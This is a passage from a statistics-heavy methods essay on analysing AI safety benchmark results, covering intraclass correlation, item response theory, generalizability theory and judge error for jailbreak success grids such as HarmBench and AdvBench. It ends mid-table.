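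These two findings are equivalent on the 0/1 scale. Any set of zeros and ones with an average of 83% has a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14, so more variance between questions means less within them. The penguin task therefore has the higher ICC(1). Two sets of harmful prompts with the same attack success rate could differ in the same way.

### Why the base rate changes ICC(1)

The total variance of yes-or-no data is p(1−p), where p is the base rate. It is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only about 0.06 at 6%. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence, and limits for how much variation is plausible* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) points out that p(1−p) is also the largest possible between-group variance at that base rate. A success grid reaches this maximum when every prompt either always or never succeeds. ICC(1) is therefore the between-prompt variance as a fraction of its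 maximum.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. Near a probability p, one unit of log-odds changes the probability by about p(1−p). If the prompts have a small spread on the log-odds scale, their probabilities have a variance of about var(a) × p²(1−p)². Dividing this by p(1−p) gives

ICC(1) ≈ var(a) × p(1−p)

So for a given spread of difficulty, ICC(1) is highest at a base rate of 50% and falls toward zero as the base rate approaches 0% or 100%. The approximation fails for large spreads, but the pattern remains. In the next table, half the prompts always lie two log-odds units above the center and half lie two units below it.

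| Center | Success probability of the two halves | Base rate | ICC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% and 12% | 50% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 50% and 2% | 26% | 0.30 |
| −4 | 12% and 0.2% | 6% | 0.06 |

In every row, the odds of success are 55 times as high for the easy prompts as for the hard ones. Only the overall level of success changes, as it would if developers made all the models more robust by the same amount. The same prompts remain the easy ones for every model, but a researcher who saw ICC(1) drop from 0.58 to 0.06 might wrongly conclude that each model had developed its own weak spots.

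Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who share a clinic. *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data* (Gulliford, Adams and colleagues, 2005) examined 188 intraclass correlations from a database of British general practices and 136 from a review of health studies. In both sets, the coefficient rose with the share of patients who had the outcome. As that share went from 1% to 40%, the predicted coefficient rose from 0.008 to 0.075 in the database and from 0.002 to 0.046 in the review.

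### A version for the log-odds scale

The logistic model has its own intraclass correlation. Suppose that behind every result there is a continuous score, and that the judge records a 1 when it exceeds zero. For interchangeable models, the score is μ + aᵢ + e, where e is chance. If e follows the standard logistic distribution, the probability of a 1 is exactly the one in the logistic model. That distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the prompts' share of the variance in the hidden score is

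ICC on the log-odds scale = var(a) / (var(a) + π²/3)

The prompts in the last table have a var(a) of 4, so this version gives 0.55 in every row.

Both versions are correct, but they measure different things. ICC(1) measures how well one model's result predicts another's. At the 6% base rate, a prompt that broke one model breaks a second 12% of the time, and a prompt that failed to break the first breaks the second 6% of the time. One result is therefore a weak predictor of another, and 0.06 is a fair summary. The log-odds version measures how much prompts differ in difficulty, relative to a fixed amount of random variation. It is better for judging whether the same differences between prompts would remain if the models under attack were more robust.

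Confusing the two can cause serious errors. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn that some statistical software reports the log-odds version after fitting a logistic model. They tell researchers not to use it directly to plan the size of a trial, which depends on the correlation between actual yes-or-no outcomes. The calculation uses the factor 1 + (m−1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic. With four models in place of the patients, the factor is 1.2 in the last row of the table, but the log-odds version would give 2.6.

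The value π²/3 is a convention that comes with the logistic curve, not an estimate from the data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses the same convention to study agent leaderboards. Breen and Ermisch point out that when the within-group variance is fixed, any difference between two coefficients can come only from the between-group variance. If the models in a grid have strong weaknesses of their own and each cell has only one run, the logistic model can't represent those weaknesses separately and will instead estimate a smaller var(a), as though the prompts were more alike.

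It is also uncertain how much the log-odds version depends on the base rate. Using published data, Chatfield and Farewell found that measures on the log-odds scale transferred better than ICC(1) between outcomes of different frequency. But a simulation study, *Association of intracluster correlation measures with outcome prevalence for binary outcomes* (2021), found that all of the several alternatives to ICC(1) it compared still varied with how common the outcome was. When the intraclass correlation was about 0.05, the least affected measure was one version of the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between two normally distributed hidden scores.

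### Moving HarmBench to AdvBench's base rate

To estimate how much of the contrast between 0.53 and 0.25 comes from the base rate, one can take a spread of difficulty that produces 0.53 at HarmBench's base rate, shift all the prompts until the base rate is 74.7%, and recalculate ICC(1). If the result is near 0.25, the base rate could explain the contrast. Many different spreads produce 0.53, so the next table shows results for three of them, along with the prompts' share of the variance on the hidden scale for each benchmark.

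| Assumed distribution of difficulty | HarmBench's ICC(1) at AdvBench's base rate | Hidden-scale share, HarmBench | Hidden-scale share, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Beta distribution of success probabilities | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Normal distribution on the probit scale | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

(The probit scale replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. The beta row keeps the standard deviation in log-odds constant, using an exact formula that Chatfield and Farewell give.)

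With two clusters, the base rate explains nearly all of the contrast. HarmBench's clusters would have success probabilities of 82% and 9%. Shifting both upward would raise the first to 98%, where it can barely rise further, and the second to 52%, where results are almost as unpredictable as possible. The gap would shrink from 73 points to 46.

With a normal distribution, the base rate explains almost none of the contrast. A bell curve has many prompts of medium difficulty, so it must be very wide to give an ICC(1) of 0.53. Many prompts then succeed nearly always or nearly never, and shifting the curve mostly moves prompts from the second group to the first. The beta distribution is in between, and there the base rate explains about a third of the contrast.

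The counts from the four chat models don't settle the matter, because neither simple distribution fits both benchmarks. If the models are interchangeable, two equal clusters would produce about 48 HarmBench prompts that break exactly one model, but there are only 25. They would also produce about 106 AdvBench prompts that break exactly three, but there are 150. The beta distribution fits AdvBench well but misses HarmBench's counts by a similar margin.

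Chatfield and Farewell calculate the intraclass correlation for probabilities spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1 for a given average, and suggest that real values will rarely be higher. Their calculation gives about 0.33 at HarmBench's base rate and 0.26 at AdvBench's. AdvBench's actual value of 0.25 is close to this, but HarmBench's 0.53 is far higher, so the probabilities for HarmBench's prompts must bunch near 0 and 1. Chatfield and Farewell had groups such as clinics and schools in mind, and the prompts in a benchmark can easily differ more than those groups do.

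If the 116 HarmBench prompts that broke no model could never succeed, perhaps because the models lack the ability to answer them, they would have no finite position on the log-odds scale, and no shift would make them succeed. HarmBench's base rate could then never exceed 64%, so it would make no sense to ask what its ICC(1) would be at 74.7%.

The small models that Chang and colleagues trained from scratch make the uncertainty easier to see, because the runs differ in average non-refusal rate as well as size. At rates of 49%, 70% and 78%, the ceilings on single-run ICC(1) were 0.46, 0.29 and 0.21. Starting from 0.46 and shifting two equal clusters to the higher rates predicts 0.31 and 0.22, within 0.02 of the actual ceilings, while a normal distribution predicts 0.44 and 0.43. Under the two-cluster assumption, the smaller models distinguish between prompts about as much as the larger ones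 and just refuse less often. Under the normal assumption, they distinguish between prompts much less, which is also believable for such small models.

Repeated runs would help choose between these accounts. With 20 runs per cell, as in Chang and colleagues' data, a histogram of success rates would show whether the prompts form clusters or a smooth range. For the four chat models, even ten runs on each of HarmBench's 116 apparent failures would show how many sometimes succeed.

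### The case for zeros and ones

Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009), in *The Intra‐Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials*, note that the usual intraclass correlation can't be related directly to the parameters of a logistic model with normally distributed group effects. Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002), in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, describe how to compare the two by simulation. One draws several thousand values of aᵢ from the fitted normal distribution and converts each to a probability. The variance of these probabilities is the between-group variance, and the average of p(1−p) is the within-group variance. The intraclass correlation on the 0/1 scale is the between-group variance divided by the sum of the two.

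Goldstein and colleagues compared this method with three others on data about whether 800 British respondents preferred the Conservatives in the 1983 election. The simulation gave 0.034, treating the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers gave 0.036, and the log-odds version gave 0.041. For people with left-wing attitudes, whose predicted probability of voting Conservative was 7.6%, the simulation gave 0.011 but the ordinary linear model gave 0.026. Analyzing zeros and ones directly is therefore safe when probabilities are moderate, but a linear model with predictors can be very inaccurate when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

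They also doubt that the hidden score always makes sense. A hidden score is reasonable for an exam, where a pass means that a continuous mark exceeded a threshold, but less so for votes or deaths. Attacks on language models include both kinds of outcome. A judge who decides whether an answer is detailed enough to be harmful applies a threshold to something continuous, while a model's refusal or compliance may be more like a vote.

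Martin and colleagues had a continuous measure of blood sugar for diabetes patients at 430 British general practices, and its intraclass correlation was 0.032. When they recorded only whether each patient's value exceeded 7.5%, as about a third did, the correlation fell to 0.026. It fell because the yes-or-no version discarded information, not because the practices had become more alike. For most harmful prompts, nobody has the continuous measurement, so the analyst has to assume the shape of its distribution.

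ICC(1) needs no such assumption, which is why Breen and Ermisch prefer it. The log-odds version depends heavily on rare events that a study may never observe. A prompt that succeeds 0.1% of the time is 2.3 log-odds units from one that succeeds 1% of the time, the same distance as between 50% and 91%. In a grid with four models, both rare prompts would almost certainly have a row of zeros, and their estimated log-odds would depend largely on the assumed bell curve. Such differences matter to someone who expects thousands of attempts, but measuring them takes hundreds of runs per prompt.

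After choosing the 0/1 scale, analysts still have to choose an estimator, and ICC(1) from the analysis of variance is one of many. In *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data*, Ridout and colleagues (1999) reviewed estimators for yes-or-no data, compared them in a large simulation, and identified several useful ones.

The 0/1 values for AdvBench and HarmBench show on which benchmark one chat model's result better predicts another's, but they don't establish that HarmBench's prompts differ more in underlying difficulty. HarmBench has the larger share on the hidden scale under all three distributions in the table, though the gap ranges from 0.09 to 0.32.

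### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian form of the same approach, with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models also predict log-odds, but each unknown quantity starts with a prior, a distribution of values that seem plausible before the test. Updating the prior with the test data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how uncertain the quantity remains. Each group's estimate also draws on data from related groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially when a test has fewer than 20 results.

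In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is halfway between the two accuracies, with a much wider interval. A benchmark that mixes categories of harmful request in unequal numbers could benefit from the same approach.

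This example combines all the answers in a domain into one count, so it has no term for the difficulty of individual questions and can't produce an intraclass correlation for them. The framework allows one to add such a term. It could then give a distribution for the prompts' share of the variance instead of a single number, and that distribution would reflect the uncertainty from having only four chat models.

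The prior matters most in this situation. When Luettgau and colleagues compare two language models, their prior for the standard deviation between models puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 log-odds units. Two models provide almost no information about that standard deviation, so the posterior will be close to the prior. Using the same prior for prompts would mean assuming, before seeing any data, that the log-odds intraclass correlation is almost certainly below about 0.01. Data from hundreds of prompts would probably outweigh that assumption, but data from four models might not outweigh a similar one about the differences between models.

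## Prompt difficulty estimated from 192 models

An intraclass correlation describes a whole benchmark. It can show that prompts differ in how often they succeed, but not which prompts are hard or which ones separate robust models from weak ones. The logistic model that NIST recommends gives each prompt its own difficulty, but it assumes that all prompts separate models equally well. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, can allow this to vary by prompt.

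*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0, and each benchmark's own judge scored the responses. Most of the prompts are plain requests without an attack. Two of the benchmarks don't measure harmful compliance. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

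In these data, a 1 marks the response that the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal. The table is therefore a success grid with the zeros and ones swapped, which doesn't change ICC(1).

### Difficulty and discrimination

The study uses the two-parameter model, in which the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is

P = logistic(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns log-odds into a probability. The model's ability, θₘ, is its general tendency to respond safely, scaled so that the mean across models is about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. The prompt's difficulty, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time, so only very robust models reliably respond safely to a difficult prompt. The prompt's discrimination, aⱼ, is how steeply the probability of a safe response rises with ability around that point.

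Take two prompts that both have a difficulty of 0, one with a discrimination of 0.5 and the other with a discrimination of 2.

| Model's ability | Safe responses when a = 0.5 | Safe responses when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |

The gap between a fairly weak model and a fairly robust one is 24 points on the blunter prompt and 76 on the sharper one. A prompt's Fisher information, a²P(1−P), measures how much it contributes to an estimate of ability. For a model with an ability of 0, this is 0.0625 when a = 0.5 and 1 when a = 2, so 16 of the blunter prompts provide as much information as one of the sharper ones. The sharper prompt is more informative only over a limited range of abilities. At an ability of 3, a model nearly always passes it, and the blunter prompt provides almost four times as much information.

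ICC(1) can't distinguish these prompts because it depends only on how many models each prompt breaks, while discrimination concerns which models those are. If half the models have an ability of −1 and the other half 1, both prompts succeed on half the models on average.

On all eight benchmarks, the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold, and a likelihood-ratio test rejects a simpler model in which all prompts have the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the two models using AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The model with varying discriminations has the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the simpler model has the better BIC on seven of them.

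AIC and BIC disagree because they penalize extra parameters differently. On HarmBench, separate discriminations require 295 more parameters, and the published figures imply that each one improves the fit by about 4.1 points on average. If all discriminations were equal, the expected improvement would be about 1 point. The improvement of 4.1 exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 points per parameter but not BIC's penalty of about 5.1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dismiss BIC's preference partly because the discrimination estimates vary so much, but noisy estimates would vary a lot even if the true values were fairly similar.

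Another reason for caution comes from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), in which Stewart, Botter and colleagues took HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and hid a fifth of the responses. With a single ability per model, giving every prompt the same discrimination predicted the hidden responses better than giving each its own, with a log-loss of 0.330 against 0.470 (lower is better). The software, py-irt, may be partly responsible, because it recovered known parameters much less accurately than the alternatives in simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026). Prompts almost certainly differ in discrimination, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

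### Three factors

Fitting each benchmark separately gives every model eight abilities, one per benchmark. If safety were a single property, a model's rank on one benchmark would largely determine its rank on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on the 134 models with complete scores, using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that reproduce the correlations between the abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

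| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity score or classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

OR-Bench-Hard is reversed because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Model abilities estimated from it correlate at about −0.7 with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so averaging the three scores partly cancels what they measure. Some of the selection criteria favor two factors, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" to be robust.

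AdvBench and HarmBench load on different factors, although both consist of harmful requests and the two factors correlate at 0.65. The two benchmarks may measure different kinds of robustness, but the split between factors also matches the split between types of judge exactly, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss. If a text-matching rule misclassifies the way certain models phrase refusals, it would distort their estimated abilities on AdvBench and Health-ORSC in the same way, and that alone could make those two benchmarks correlate. Scoring AdvBench's responses with HarmBench's judge would show how much of the split between factors remains.

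The result therefore can't be applied directly to the four chat models with ICC(1) values of 0.25 and 0.53. Those models were tested under an attack, and the same two judges scored both benchmarks.

One ability per model is not enough to describe the HarmBench results, even when the judges stay the same. Stewart and colleagues gave each model separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright prompts, which reduced the log-loss from 0.322, for the best version with one ability, to 0.258. The standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. They point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. After they removed the copyright prompts, separating standard from contextual prompts still reduced the log-loss, but by less, from 0.293 to 0.278.

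They also looked for prompts on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behaved differently despite having the same estimated ability. They found 13 such prompts out of 398 when they estimated one ability per model, but only one when they estimated a separate ability for each of the three categories. Some apparently model-specific failures may be weaknesses in a whole category of prompts, although estimating ability by category can also hide real differences between developers.

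The two-parameter model has no term for a weakness that only one model has. It allows one kind of prompt-by-model interaction, since differences in discrimination make the gap between weak and robust models wider on some prompts than on others. But the four attacked chat models were almost equally easy to break on average. If their abilities are nearly equal, the formula gives them nearly the same probability on every prompt and treats almost all of their disagreement as chance. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds the missing term by placing models and test questions on a two-dimensional map. For a given overall ability and question difficulty, a model is more likely to answer correctly the closer it is to the question.

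Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence that models of equal ability can behave quite differently. In 41 pairs of models, a 40-prompt test could not distinguish the two models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet they got different labels on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, since models' results also differed from their earlier ones, typically on 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer and 25% in TruthfulQA.

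### Prompts on which every model agrees

A prompt that every model refuses has no variance within its row, but its average differs from the base rate, so it adds only to the between-prompt variance. In item response theory, any sufficiently low difficulty fits such a prompt, and it provides no information about which model is safer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore drop unanimous prompts and those with no valid answers, leaving 5,067 of the 5,255 prompts.

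Few prompts get the same label across so many models. All 520 AdvBench prompts remain, so each got both labels at least once. Among the four attacked chat models, 250 of these 520 prompts had unanimous labels, as did 184 of HarmBench's 320. The panels differ in size and judges as well as in the attack, and with up to 192 models, a judge has many chances to mislabel a response and make a unanimous prompt look mixed.

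Unanimous prompts have a large effect on ICC(1). Adding 520 requests to AdvBench that none of the four chat models would ever fulfill would halve every attack success rate and leave the models in the same order, but it would raise ICC(1) from 0.25 to 0.70. The formula for ICC(1) is 1 − D/(2p(1−p)), where D is the rate at which two models disagree and p is the base rate. The added prompts shrink D and p by the same factor, so those changes cancel, while 1−p grows. Adding prompts that always fail therefore raises ICC(1) whenever the models disagree on some of the others.

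Dropping unanimous prompts has the opposite effect. Without them, ICC(1) for the four chat models would be −0.14 on AdvBench and −0.13 on HarmBench. Because of this distortion, researchers shouldn't compute ICC(1) on a small grid after cleaning it for item response theory.

A high ICC(1) does not mean that a benchmark ranks models well. If half the prompts break all four models and the other half break none, ICC(1) is 1, but every model has an attack success rate of 50%. If two models fail on every prompt and the other two never fail, ICC(1) is at its minimum of −1/3 because every prompt breaks exactly two models, but a single prompt is enough to tell the weak models from the robust ones.

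### Saturation and short tests

A benchmark becomes saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every prompt. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Stewart and colleagues likewise found that three of the four HELM Safety datasets that could measure refusal were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. HarmBench's was 67%. (Stanford AIMS Lab lists HarmBench as saturated too, but Stewart and colleagues count a response as safe only if both judges gave it a perfect score, which leaves more variation.)

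Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can still separate models near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differ by nearly five units of ability. Most of that distance comes from the change of scale, since the log-odds of the two scores are 3.8 units apart. Ability and raw score also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. A score of 0.999 means one failure in 1,000 prompts, so the order of the safest models may depend on a few responses that could change in another run.

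If many prompts contribute little, a short test may rank models almost as well as the full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues tried an adaptive test, which updates its estimate of a model's ability after every response and picks the prompt with the most Fisher information at that estimate. They estimated the prompts' difficulty and discrimination from some of the models, ran the adaptive test on ten others, and repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits. The next table gives the average rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark.

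| Benchmark | Full size | Prompts used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts chosen by the adaptive test are enough for a correlation of 0.91. With 38 prompts, its advantage over random selection is small, with correlations of 0.94 for the adaptive test and 0.93 for random selection. On SafetyBench, random selection does much better than the adaptive test at the size shown.

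On HarmBench, 17 random prompts do as well as 17 chosen ones, probably because the models vary a lot. A score from 17 random prompts has a standard error of around 11 percentage points, so it can only reproduce a ranking if the models' true scores are far apart. In Stewart and colleagues' version of the HarmBench data, closed models average 78% and open-weight ones 51%. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that random prompts do as well because the models vary little.

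Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got better results from adaptive testing on HarmBench. With about ten prompts, adaptive testing estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection, and the rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94. But with 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Short tests of this kind are useful for comparing models but not for studying shared failure, because they over-represent prompts on which models disagree. An ICC(1) computed from them would therefore be too low.

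### How many models it takes

In human testing, thousands of people typically answer a limited number of questions, while safety benchmarks have many prompts and few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the conditions standard estimation methods were designed for. In the simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, adding prompts improved the estimates of models' abilities but did little for the estimates of difficulty and discrimination, which improved only when more models were added.

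*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that the error in estimated difficulty and discrimination falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models. Halving the error takes four times as many models. For a prompt that succeeds against half of all models, the standard error of its success rate is 25 percentage points with four models and 3.6 with 192. Querying the same model repeatedly reduces noise between runs but doesn't add an independent model.

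Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. If only the weakest models in a panel fail a prompt, an infinitely steep curve fits best, and the estimate grows without limit. With four models this would happen often, because it occurs whenever the weakest one, two or three fail a prompt and the rest pass.

The problem persists with far larger panels. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The prompts retained only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so much of their apparent discrimination was noise. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, raised retention to 68% and 76%.

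Part of that improvement is automatic. A very strong prior would give every prompt the same discrimination in both halves, so retention would be 100% even though the estimates contained no information about individual prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests the improvement is at least partly real.

Difficulty is easier to estimate, and some researchers estimate it with small panels of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses 12 models on tests of ability such as mathematics and coding, and reports that the difficulty estimates stay stable when any one model is removed. This is a weak test of stability because the estimates before and after the removal share 11 models. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, compared difficulty estimates from two separate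 groups of 500 models on the knowledge test MMLU and found a correlation of 0.992.

A figure as high as 0.992 is compatible with a low ICC(1) because it describes an average over many raters. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, from 500 models to one, gives roughly 0.20, so single models may agree on MMLU's questions about as weakly as the four chat models agreed on AdvBench.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that versions of item response theory that score answers only as right or wrong become unstable with few models. Its alternative also considers which wrong option each model picks, and gives useful estimates from only five models. Harmful requests have no fixed set of wrong answers, so this method wouldn't work for a success grid.

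Large panels also contain many related models, but the standard methods treat models as independent test-takers. Four developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google) account for 88 of the 192 models, and two of the catalog entries appear to be the same model. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, from only 50 combinations of model family and size. As Stewart and colleagues note, models from one developer share training methods and "are not independent examinees". The true uncertainty is therefore larger than it would be with the same number of independent models. ICC(1) has the same weakness, as the 150 small models with known training histories show.

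ICC(1) needs far fewer results per prompt than the two-parameter model. It estimates a single ratio from all the rows together, so a few hundred prompts can determine it fairly precisely for a given panel, even with only four results per prompt. It is the better choice for testing whether a handful of models fail on the same prompts under a new attack. For the four chat models, the two-parameter model would have to discard every prompt on which all four had the same result, which is nearly half of AdvBench and more than half of HarmBench. It would then have to estimate two numbers for each remaining prompt from four binary results.

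Item response theory is worth using when there are results from a hundred or more varied models and someone wants to select prompts, find faulty ones or compare models that answered different prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks that many future models will take, but say it may not be worth the effort for a one-off evaluation. They also caution that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested, so a new generation of models may require new estimates.

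## Judges, scaffolds and benchmarks as further sources of variance

ICC(1) and item response theory both start from a finished table of zeros and ones. A different judge, benchmark or way of running each model might have produced a different table. Generalizability theory estimates how much these choices matter by extending the one-way split of variance to as many sources as the design can separate.

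The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972, and it is now standard in educational testing. A facet is a source of variance, such as prompts, judges or occasions. A generalizability study estimates the variance from each facet and from the interactions between facets. A decision study uses these estimates to predict how precise another design would be, for example one with twice as many judges. The Spearman–Brown formula is the simplest decision study, with only one facet to enlarge.

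Like the models in a success grid, each facet can be random or fixed. If the judges are random, the choice of these particular judges is a source of error. If they are fixed, the conclusion applies only to these judges, and their average severity is not a source of error.

### Ranking prompts and ranking models

The object of measurement is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, and differences between objects are the signal. On a success grid, the objects can be either prompts or models. ICC(1) with prompts as groups measures how reliably the prompts can be ranked by success rate. In a safety comparison, the objects are the models, and researchers need to know how reliably they can be ranked by failure rate.

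Both coefficients use the two-way model from earlier, with a variance var(a) for prompts, var(m) for models, and var(v) for interaction and noise together. With results from k models, the reliability of the prompts' ranking is

G(prompts) = var(a) / (var(a) + var(v)/k)

With results on n prompts, the reliability of the models' ranking is

G(models) = var(m) / (var(m) + var(v)/n)

For a single model, the formula for prompts gives the consistency form, ICC(3,1).

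The formula for models omits the variance between prompts because every model is tested on the same prompts. An easy prompt therefore raises all their success rates and leaves their order unchanged. The next table gives the results of both formulas for the four chat models attacked on AdvBench and HarmBench.

| Estimated reliability | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ranked from one model's results | 0.25 | 0.53 |
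| Prompts, ranked from four models' results | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Models, ranked from one prompt | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Models, ranked from all prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 |

A single prompt gives almost no information about which model is more robust, because the model main effect is about 1% of the variance or less. Using hundreds of prompts averages out most of the remaining variance. By this estimate, AdvBench therefore ranks the four models fairly reliably, even though results on individual prompts correlate only weakly across models.

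But the 0.72 is very uncertain because it depends on a variance estimated from only four models. The usual 95% interval for normally distributed scores runs from about 0.13 to 0.98, compared with 0.19 to 0.30 for AdvBench's ICC(1).

### The error in an average safety score

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories, which left 141 responses after Messing dropped three refusals. Three language models then judged each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 judgments and costing about $12.

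The quantity of interest is the average share of responses that the judges call safe. Nobody is ranking prompts or models here, so every component is error, including real differences between responses. The November 2026 revision of the paper gives these shares for the largest components:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall severity | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
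| Response-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and instruction wording | 12.4% |

These percentages can't be compared with an ICC(1), which describes single results, because averaging shrinks each source of variance by a different amount. The variance between judges is divided by three, the variance between responses by 141, and the response-by-judge interaction by 3 × 141 = 423. Reversing these divisions shows that in single judgments the variance from the response-by-judge interaction is more than 50 times as large as the variance from differences in judges' severity. The paper's first version, from April, reported shares of the variance of single judgments, and the response-by-judge interaction was the largest, at 43.9%.

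The judges differ little in how many responses they call safe, but they disagree a great deal about which ones. The small difference in severity still accounts for most of the error in the average, because adding responses does not reduce it. Noise between repeats is large for a single response but contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

The practical advice also depends on whether the judges count as random. The April version treated them as fixed, so their severity didn't count as error, and it found that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance most, by 38.7%. With the November shares, doubling the responses would cut the variance by about 19%, while doubling the judges would cut it by about 36%.

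Three judges are a poor basis for estimating how much judges differ in general, so the 43.8% could easily be far off. The estimate also depends on the scale. About 94% of the judgments were "safe", and in the April analysis a logistic model raised the response-by-judge interaction's share of the variance from 44% to 87%. Better judges may not solve the problem. When Messing tried three frontier models as judges, the interaction was 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% for the original judges in the same comparison.

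We also can't tell from the study how much of the variance lies between prompts, because it treats each response as a single item. This merges the difficulty of the prompt with the robustness of the model that answered it.

### How judge errors enter ICC(1)

When one judge labels a whole success grid, the judge's errors have no separate variance term, so they are counted in the other components. A judge who is equally harsh on every response only raises the base rate. If the judge makes the same mistake for every model on a prompt, perhaps because the topic sounds dangerous, the mistake looks like prompt difficulty and raises ICC(1). If the judge misreads one model's style, that model looks easier or harder to break than it is. Errors that vary independently from cell to cell look like model-specific failure or run noise and lower ICC(1).

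Written as a formula, the ICC(1) from a single judge is approximately

ICC(1) = (var(prompt) + var(prompt × judge)) / total variance

where var(prompt × judge) is the variance from the judge's particular leanings on particular prompts. Models that share no weaknesses can therefore have a positive ICC(1).

Such errors can be very common. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, with and without attacks. A group of language models scored each response for whether it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable and whether it gave practical help, and fixed rules turned the scores into a verdict. This evaluator, the most balanced of those they tried, passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labeled as violations and flagged 37.9% of those that humans labeled acceptable.

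Two extreme cases show what errors at these rates could do to ICC(1) when the true base rate is 50%.

| True pattern | Judge's errors | True ICC(1) | Measured ICC(1) |
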